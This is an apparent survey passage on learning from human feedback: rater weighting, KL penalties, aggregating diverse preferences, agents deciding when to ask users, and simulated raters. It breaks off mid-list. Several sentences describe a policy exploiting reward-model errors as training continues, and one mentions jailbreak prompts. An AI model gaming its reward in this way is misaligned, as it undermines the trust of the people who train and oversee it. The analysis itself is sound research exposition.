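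The formula also treats every label as independent evidence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Two approvals from one programmer with a mistaken idea should then count for much less than the formula's odds of 16 to 1.

Even so, the method worked with real people. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge videos of Pac-Man games and set $C$ to 0.7 for all of them. On one board, agents averaged 462 points per game during learning with the volunteers' labels, 444 with labels from a simulated teacher and 426 with none. On another, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The volunteers accepted several ways of winning, but the simulated teacher was based on only one and marked other winning moves as wrong, so the simulation understated how useful the method was here.

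Both studies used games with so few situations that the agent could count the labels for each one separately. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the count with a neural network that generalises between situations and treats each label as a noisy version of an unknown correct one. They tested it only in simulation.

### Checkable rewards and preferences in language models

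Developers of language models meet the same problem when a program can check part of an answer, such as the result of a calculation, but only people can judge the rest. *AutoRule* (2025) describes a method in which a language model marks each answer against $K$ yes-or-no rules. The training reward is the fraction of rules satisfied, plus the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty. The formula has no explicit weights, but the scale of each term acts as one. If nobody rescales the scores, breaking one of ten rules lowers the reward by 0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 between two answers' scores means that raters prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time, so a rule that somebody considers essential may count for almost nothing.

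DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began training its reasoning model R1 with checkable rewards and added preferences in the final stages. It did so because an early version, trained only on rewards from fixed rules, used language poorly and mixed several languages in one answer, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model that assigns rewards becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, so DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps where it had no reliable signal.

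Knox and Stone use the opposite order, starting with the trainer's approval and phasing it out. The difference makes sense because the human signal is used differently in each case. In action biasing, it only influences which actions the agent tries, and the task reward later corrects for bad guidance. In R1's final stages, it is part of the reward the policy is trained to maximise, so longer training gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

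### Human feedback against the starting model

In RLHF, the KL coefficient $\beta$ weighs raters' judgements against the reference model. For two answers to the same prompt, the solution given in the previous section reduces to

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

As in policy shaping, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor for human opinion. For a reward gap of 1, this factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

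At $\beta = 1$, the policy chooses the better answer 73% of the time, as often as the raters do. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds of choosing that answer to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters had given the same verdict, so the policy chooses it 99.995% of the time. This is reasonable if the other 27% of the raters' choices were mistakes. If those choices came from people who wanted a different kind of answer, the share of outputs of that kind falls from 27% to 0.005%.

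The result also depends on how often the reference model gives each answer. Suppose it gives the worse answer nine times as often as the better one. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy still gives the worse answer 77% of the time, even though the raters prefer the other. The better answer becomes the more likely one only if $\beta$ is below $1/\ln 9$, or about 0.46.

Unlike the weight in policy shaping, $\beta$ doesn't depend on how much evidence there is. A reward model may predict a gap of 1 because hundreds of raters compared similar answers, or it may extrapolate the same gap for a kind of answer absent from its training data. The policy responds in the same way to both. A high $\beta$ limits the damage from bad predictions, but it also reduces the influence of well-supported judgements. Liu and colleagues note that tuning this penalty can materially change how the final model behaves.

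### Raters of unequal reliability

Suppose three raters judge which of two answers is correct. One, who is right 90% of the time, says A. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. A majority vote picks B. But the first rater's verdict multiplies the odds on A by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each of the others divides them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The odds on A are therefore $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$ to 1, so A has an 80% chance of being correct.

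Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which a rater who is right with probability $p$ has the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20 and the 60% raters have 0.41 each, so it takes six of them to outvote her. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, because the opposite of her answer is right 70% of the time. These weights are the best possible if the raters err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

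The difficulty is knowing $p$ when there is no answer key. Dawid and Skene gave the standard solution in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*:

1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing her answers with the guesses.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and go back to step 2 until the numbers settle.

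This can look circular, but the raters' agreement with one another carries real information. If the three raters above err independently, the good one agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the two weak ones agree with each other on only 52%. For rater $i$, let $q_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. If two raters agree on a fraction $a_{ij}$ of questions, then $2a_{ij} - 1 = q_i q_j$. The three agreement rates therefore give

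$$q_1^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

so $q_1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 90\%$, without anybody having looked up an answer. (It does require assuming that the raters do better than chance, since three raters who were wrong equally often would agree just as much.)

This calculation depends heavily on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose the two weak raters are still right 60% of the time but share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, and so agree on 90% of questions. The same calculation now puts their accuracy at 95% and the good rater's at 59%. Collecting more answers only makes these wrong estimates more precise. A few questions with known answers would expose the error.

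For comparisons, the usual approach puts reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which each rater has a parameter $\kappa$ that multiplies the gap in scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

When the gap is 1, a rater with $\kappa = 2.20$ picks the better answer 90% of the time, and a rater with $\kappa = 0.41$ picks it 60% of the time. When the gap is 3, the weaker rater picks it 77% of the time. Letting accuracy rise with the gap is more realistic than assuming a fixed error rate, because large differences are easier to see.

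A single reliability score per rater is still crude, since a programmer may judge code well and legal advice badly. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that lets reliability vary with the type of prompt or with the rater's background, including demographic information. Using background seems risky to me as a default for matters of taste, because every model in this family assumes one true ranking. A rater who wants something different from the majority looks the same as one who makes many mistakes, so a model that links reliability to background could discount a whole group's judgements because its preferences differ.

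### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input. It may be the rater's identity, her mood, or which of two sets of instructions she was following. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

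A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose an answer could include information that the wealthier 80% of users find a nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, but that is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. Including it is worth +1.2 per user on average, yet the answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average. That helps only if people use the rating scale in the same way, so that one person's 10 means as much as another's.

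The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers with 60% of raters, so its average is 60%. B beats A with 40% and C with 100%, so its average is 70%. C's average is 20%. B therefore wins the Borda count, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A. With equal starting odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would give B about 95% of the time.

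Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how strongly each group feels. If the majority like B nearly as much as A and the minority detest A, B is the better compromise. If the majority like only A and the minority barely care, A is better. The comparisons are the same in both cases.

The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with its unchanged 60%. To plan this, raters have to care about the result and know roughly what the others want, which is more plausible for organised users of a product than for contractors paid by the hour.

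Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the judgements. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The method can reveal a disagreement, but the designer still has to decide how to handle it.

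### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, makes that decision in favour of whichever group fares worst. The method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, using the same kind of alternating estimation as Dawid and Skene, and fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$. It then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

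In the example above, suppose each group scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its last 0, and ignore the KL penalty. Always giving B scores 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. Giving A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time scores an average of 1.33 for both, which is the highest possible score for the worse-off group.

That calculation does not include group sizes, so the answer would be the same if the minority were 1% of raters. A small group, or a few people pretending to be one, can therefore have as much influence as everyone else together. This is defensible for serious harms, as with the Pell Grant, but less so for formatting preferences.

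Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable between groups, but comparisons determine only the gaps between scores within each group. Adding 5 to all the minority's scores leaves those gaps unchanged, but the majority then looks worse off under any policy, so the method gives A every time, the minority's last choice. A designer has to make a further assumption to set a common zero and a common unit.

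### Axioms from social choice

For decades, economists have studied rules for combining preferences, a field called social choice theory. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose their rule by deciding which properties, or axioms, it should have. One such property is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option does not change which kind of option wins.

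The Borda count lacks this property, as the example above shows. With only A and B on offer, A wins by 60% to 40%. Everybody ranks C directly below B, as they would a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and adding C makes B win. Language models often produce near-copies, so the winner can depend on which answers a developer happened to sample.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) tests reward learning against two other axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the scores follow it. The paper proves that the usual Bradley–Terry fit can violate both axioms when the reward model is restricted to a weighted sum of an answer's features. In the three-answer example, the fit violates pairwise majority consistency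 even without that restriction, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the scores do not follow that ranking. The paper proposes a rule that ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, subject to Pareto optimality. Under this rule, A comes first in the example because it wins both of its contests.

It does so by giving 40% of raters their last choice, however strongly they object. Arrow's theorem of 1951 rules out a perfect alternative. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, order any two options without regard to how people rank the others, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. The axioms also come from elections, where voters can rank a short list of candidates, but a language model can give endlessly many answers, and each rater sees only a few of them.

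### Separate scores for separate people

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 tries to avoid a single ranking altogether. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised reward model from 2026 in which the score of an answer is

$$r(v,x,y) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes the answer, $v$ describes the rater, and the matrix $\Theta$ determines how much each kind of rater values each feature. The model restricts $\Theta$ to a few underlying patterns of taste, so it can learn about one person from others with similar tastes. In the three-answer example, a policy trained on such scores could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, so everyone would get their first choice.

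*RLBFF* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, lets users state their priorities, so a model doesn't have to guess them from the users' backgrounds. The method turns written human feedback into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as whether code is readable, and trains a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Users can then choose which principles count, but they have to know what they want and be able to name it.

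Personal scores work only when people can receive different outputs. Two programmers can each get an explanation of a bug at the length they like, but if they share a codebase, the agent has to commit one fix for both of them.

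## When an agent should ask: models and simulated tests

The weights in the previous section apply to judgements that people have already given. A running agent also has to decide whether to interrupt someone to ask for one. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave the classic rule that an agent should estimate how well acting, doing nothing and asking would each turn out on average, and choose the best. If the alternative to asking is to go ahead, the agent should ask when an answer is expected to prevent more loss than the interruption would cause.

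Suppose a coding agent estimates a 20% chance that it has misunderstood a request, and a misunderstanding would mean 30 minutes of rework. Going ahead without asking would then lead to 6 minutes of rework on average. A question that settles the matter and takes 2 minutes of the programmer's time saves 4 minutes on average, and asking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2/30, or about 7%. If the rework would take only 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 40%, so the agent should go ahead despite the same 20% doubt. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

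An unreliable answer can be worth much less. Suppose the agent is unsure whether old versions of the program should keep working, and the programmer answers correctly 90% of the time. Following her answer leaves a 10% risk of error, so asking avoids 3 minutes of expected rework instead of 6. If she is right only 80% of the time, asking avoids none. An answer that contradicts the agent's guess only makes the two options equally likely, so the agent has no reason to change its plan whatever she says.

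### Learning to defer

Whether to ask therefore depends on how good the person's judgement is on the case, as well as on the agent's uncertainty. A method called learning to defer estimates both from data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), a classifier, such as a program that labels X-rays, either labels a case or passes it to an expert. If the expert's time is free, the best rule is to pass on exactly those cases where the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess. The classifier should so keep a hard case if the expert is even more likely to get it wrong.

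Mozannar and Sontag train one network with an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. For a training case with true label $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The loss rewards deferring only on cases that the expert got right. Suppose that, for some type of X-ray, the most likely label is correct 80% of the time and the expert is correct 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs for that label and for "defer" are in the ratio 80 to 90, so the network defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the ratio would be 80 to 60 and the network would label the X-ray itself.

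This training needs cases with both the true label and the expert's answer. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that designers of agents rarely have equivalent data. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which a coordinating agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The team had no data that marked the right moments to interrupt the user, so they wrote a rule in plain language and refined it by trying the system out. Once a task is under way, the coordinator may turn to the user only for clarification or help, and only after the other agents have failed. The team suggests using simulated users to tune such a rule by measurement, and also tested simulated users on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

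### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), needs no estimate of the person's accuracy. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes a few actions and scores each one. The program drops every action that scores below a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

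The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses example situations with known right actions. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the designer looks up the score of the right action in each example and takes the tenth-lowest as the threshold. In a new situation, the right action stays on the list at least 90% of the time, even if the language model's scores are badly calibrated. This holds on average over situations, if new ones come from the same mix as the examples. If the person always chooses correctly from the list, the robot does the right thing at least 90% of the time.

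The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks. A language model that doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones would leave several options on most lists, and the person would have to choose nearly every time. The target also treats all mistakes equally, so heating a metal bowl counts the same as fetching the wrong cup. A designer can set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but the method doesn't calculate that target from the harm a mistake could cause.

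### Estimating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to methods based on uncertainty alone for this reason, and return to the expected-loss rule. Let $U(a)$ be the usefulness of an action $a$, which depends on what the user really wants. The value of a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a) \mid y\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big]$$

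The last term is the expected usefulness of the best action available now, and the sum is the same quantity after an answer, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts. A language model supplies the probabilities by estimating what the user may want, predicting the reply in each case, and updating its estimate after each imagined reply.

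Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. According to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), that is a special case in which asking has no downside and reducing uncertainty is the only goal. The difference matters when the most uncertain detail is trivial. Asking which of 16 colour schemes a programmer prefers can yield up to four bits of information, while asking whether to keep the old database can yield at most one. But a wrong guess about the database would do far more harm.

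Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, predicting which flight a user would choose and shopping from vague requests. They compared it with alternatives including never asking, asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Without tuning, the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

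The Gemini agent did worse when the penalty for asking was high. On a mix of animals (worth 1 point each) and diseases (worth 10), it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, although never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not lose points on average by asking, so the agent probably overestimated the value of its questions. The models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. The experimenters also chose the penalties themselves and did not measure them on people.

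Under this rule, the agent looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too soon. Suppose 100 animals are equally likely, a correct guess scores 1 point and each question deducts 0.05. A question that halves the number of possible animals raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. That adds 0.01 to the expected score, less than the 0.05 deducted, so the agent guesses straight away. Yet seven such questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35.

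Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply similar reasoning to the parameters of a tool, such as the date and destination of a flight. They distinguish between uncertainty about what the user wants and the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. They score each question by how useful a perfect answer would be, with a penalty for redundant questions. Their agent achieved 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks than strong alternatives, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

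### Several agents and one person

All these rules cover one agent at a time. A programmer with six agents can answer only one at a time, so every question also delays answers to the other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Its running example is a manager whose agents each handle a purchase. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept, and that fact may be in the records of earlier orders.

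In each period, an agent can search the records or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, but not both. It can also submit a question and carry on while the question waits. If it finds the fact itself, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in any given period with probability $a$ and then answers at most one question. A central program makes all the decisions and tries to minimise the sum of four costs:

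- $w$ for each period in which a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
- $c$ for each search
- $\kappa$ for each question submitted, because a notification interrupts the manager
- $\eta$ for each answer, because it takes up her time

Let $p$ be the chance that the fact is in the records and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

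$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chances of success for the first three searches are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.14. They fall because each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is in the records.

An agent with no other work left should therefore search up to some number of failures and then ask. How many depends on the cost of submitting a question. With $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, it should ask at once if $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if $\kappa$ is 3, and after three if $\kappa$ is 8. Once it has asked, it should go on searching while the manager is away as long as

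$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

The term in brackets is the cost of the answer and the average wait for it, both of which the agent still saves if its search succeeds. The term equals 3 here, so the agent should give up searching after five failures in total.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that it can be right for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work, even though having something useful to do meanwhile seems a natural reason to wait. Suppose $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are all 1, $c$ is 0.1, the manager is available half the time, and a single search settles whether the fact is in the records, with even odds.

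If the agent has no other work, searching first costs 1.1 for the period and the search. Half the time the search fails, and asking then costs another 4: 1 to submit the question, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The expected total is 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first. If the agent has one unit of work left, asking first has the lower expected cost, 3.55 compared with 3.60, because when the manager replies straight away, the agent can finish its work in the period that a search would have used up. Asking first also raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

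The saving is tiny in this example, but the pattern is common. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

Asking first has the lower cost here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If the agent had to give up the search once it asked, it would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. An interface that allows withdrawal can therefore lower the total cost while making the manager answer more often. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent's use of people's time by counting its questions.

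### Which question to answer first

A simple system would give each question a priority score, based on how urgent its task is and how likely a search is to succeed, and show the manager the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score based only on the task itself is always optimal. Their proof uses three tasks and a manager who is always available. Task A is urgent ($w = 4$) and its missing fact is probably in the records ($p = 0.75$). Task B is less urgent ($w = 1$) and its fact is probably not there ($p = 0.10$). Task C is the least urgent ($w = 0.5$), and only the manager can resolve it.

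If only A and B are waiting, answering A first has a lower expected cost (6.100) than answering B first (6.135). If C is also waiting, answering B first is better (7.360 against 7.650), because A will probably find its own fact by searching while the manager answers B, which leaves her free for C. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both be left waiting for her. A score that depends only on each task can't produce both orderings, because adding C doesn't change the scores of A and B.

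Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, propose a formula that has this problem. It assigns each possible intervention a predicted benefit and the expert time it would take, then picks the set with the greatest total benefit that fits into the expert's available time. Adding the benefits assumes that helping with one task does not change the value of helping with others. In their own system, people or simple heuristics set the trigger for calling the expert.

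An exact solution for many tasks is out of reach, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The pairwise coordination policy of Wang and colleagues solves small cases exactly and combines them. Let $V_i$ be the lowest possible cost of task $i$ with a person of its own, and $V_{ij}$ that of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share one. The price of sharing is

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

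Suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1, and neither can progress without an answer that only the manager can give. She is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total delay cost. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by summing all the $V_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$. In each period, it chooses the plan that minimises the immediate cost plus this estimate.

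The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing. Once no search can succeed, it is within a factor of two of optimal. While searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues offer only a test for individual cases, which takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly. Pairwise prices can also miss a bottleneck that involves three or more tasks. If every task has plenty of other work, the manager may be able to answer any two questions before either agent runs out, so every pair has a price of zero even though she cannot answer all the questions in time.

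### How the pairwise policy performed

Wang and colleagues computed the policy's expected cost on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks. The cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. They also compared the policy with three common rules. On average, its expected cost was 18.2% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 30.6% lower than that of asking in random order, and 28.7% lower than that of working until blocked, searching once and then asking.

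Coordination accounts for less than half of that advantage. A policy that makes the same calculations for each task but sets every $\Delta_{ij}$ to zero had an average cost only 1.24% above the optimum. The pairwise policy's cost was just 1.1% lower than that policy's, though up to 17.4% lower in individual sets. Coordination matters more as the person becomes busier, and in simulations with 48 tasks the reduction rose to 12.1%. For somebody with three or four agents, weighing search against asking within each task brings most of the benefit.

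In a case study, agents based on the language model gpt-6.1-sol chose suppliers without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. They could search for it or ask their manager. A search returned six documents, which might contain the real requirement alongside outdated or irrelevant ones. A script played the manager and always answered correctly. Each policy ran on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings, which combined a manager who was always or rarely available with searches that were cheap or expensive.

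The agents made no mistakes under any policy, so only cost could differ. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others when the manager was always available and searches were expensive. When she was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved 11.2% relative to the policy without coordination. The standard deviation across the ten sets was 27.2%, so this saving could easily be due to chance. Stronger evidence is how much each decision added to the expected cost, under the model, compared with the best decision. This averaged 1.50 for the policy without coordination and 0.011 for the pairwise policy.

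### Wrong probabilities and wrong answers

The policy takes $p$, $\alpha$ and $a$ as known. Wang and colleagues tested it with false values on 144 of the synthetic sets, for example by halving $p$. The average gap to the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the largest gap from 1.76% to 10.26%. The worst results came from underestimating the manager's availability by 0.2, and in that case the policy without coordination did better, with an average gap of 0.53%.

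The assumption that answers and successful searches are always correct is harder to defend, and the case study did not test it. In the earlier example, a successful search saves 3, the combined cost of an answer and the average wait for it. If one found record in ten is out of date and acting on it costs 30 in rework, the expected cost of rework is also 3. This cancels the saving, so searching is no longer worthwhile however likely it is to succeed.

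The agents in the model also can't act on a guess and repair the damage later. Horvitz's rule addresses that choice, which is common for a coding agent, whose mistakes are often easy to undo. Wang and colleagues list guessing as a future extension. Their model can currently help decide whether to look up a missing fact or ask for it, but not whether the fact is worth the effort of getting it.

### When a missing fact is still useful

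In the model, an agent can always do its other work without the missing fact. Real agents may build on a wrong assumption instead, which is another reason to ask early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly information loses its value. The researchers removed part of the instructions from 84 tasks and supplied the missing part at set points, from 10% to 90% of the number of steps an agent with full instructions would need. The agents could not ask questions, so the results do not depend on whether they noticed that something was missing. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

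| Missing information | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input data, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input data, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 steps, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, and learning it late didn't help. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since even information that arrived 90% of the way through raised the success rate well above that of agents that never received it. But the groups were small, and input data supplied 10% of the way through appears to do better than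 full instructions from the start, which is most likely noise.

These figures also leave out the loss caused by the interruption. In code repair, late information about input data gives a gain of 0.12. Under the expected-loss rule, that gain justifies a question only if a successful repair is worth more than about eight times the loss from asking.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

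Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. A simulated user supplied the missing information whenever a model asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. The researchers say no model asked at the best time, but they based the best time for questions about goals on results pooled across all the benchmarks. On the office tasks, supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point, and even agents with full instructions rarely succeeded. GPT-5.2 asked more than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of sessions against 11%, so asking more did not make up for other differences between the models.

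A separate component that looks for missing information can help agents notice gaps. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a system for coding tasks that separates this search from writing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of a set of real software problems with details removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They also report that the system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

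*CONTRA* (2026) finds that this method still often misses necessary questions. Its system collects many candidate questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. Similarly, under the expected-loss rule, a question has value only if an answer could change the action. With a limit of five questions, the system scored highest among four methods on a measure that rewards necessary questions and penalises unnecessary ones. The result held for agents built on four models.

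Most of these experiments depend on a simulated user who holds the missing fact and reveals it when asked. *ClarEval* (2026) describes one for coding tasks that uses fixed rules to decide whether a question addresses the missing detail. In one task, the instruction was to "organize" a list. A strong model asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. A less efficient model took three turns to establish the order, and a weak one asked nothing and sorted by ID. A language model judged 200 of the simulated user's decisions and agreed with 193. The rules therefore seem good at recognising a relevant question, but no people took part in the check. A real user also might not have decided on a sorting order until she saw the result.

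## Experiments with simulated raters

Training a reward model takes thousands of human comparisons, far more than the single answer an agent may need from its user during a task. The number of human judgements available for training is called the label budget, and many researchers study how much a model can learn from a limited one. A direct test would be to train many models, each with a different way of collecting comparisons, and have people judge the results. Such a study could use more judgements than the best method would save, so most researchers use a program to simulate the rater.

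When the rater is a program, researchers can also look up the scores behind its choices and use them to measure exactly how well the trained policy performs. They can't do this with human raters, who reveal what they want only through their choices.

### How to build a simulated rater

In robotics, a simulated task usually comes with a reward function, which the experimenter can hide from the agent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark this way from two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. A simulated teacher receives two short clips of the agent's behaviour, adds up the hidden reward in each and prefers the clip with the higher total. Earlier studies had used only this flawless teacher. B-Pref adds five others, each with one change:

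- The *stochastic* teacher chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs most often when the totals are close.
- The *mistaken* teacher reverses its answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The *skipping* teacher gives no answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.
- The *equal* teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.
- The *short-sighted* teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so a step seven before the last counts about half as much as the last.

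The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested learned fairly well from the flawless, skipping and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, they learned better from the skipping and equal teachers than from the flawless one. This is probably because the flawless teacher has to choose even between two nearly identical clips, and the algorithm then treats a trivial difference as a clear preference.

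Later work on noisy labels, such as *RIME* (2024), uses the same simulated teachers. These teachers make results comparable, but their mistakes are simple and independent of one another, while human mistakes often are not. Experiments with people also show that tests with simulated supervisors can rank algorithms in the wrong order.

Written answers have no built-in reward function, so experimenters train a large reward model on real human comparisons and treat its scores as the truth. For computer programs they don't need a reward model, because they can run two programs and prefer the one that passes more tests.

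### More than a tenfold saving

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a simulated rater to make an unusually strong claim about how much a model can learn from a limited number of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. The simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team had 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from creative writing to maths, and collected one choice between two answers for each prompt it used. The simulator scored both answers and chose one at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

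The team compared four ways of using these choices:

- In *offline* training, the original model writes all the answers. The team collects every choice, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy against it.
- In *periodic* training, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch after every 25,600 choices, using all the data so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
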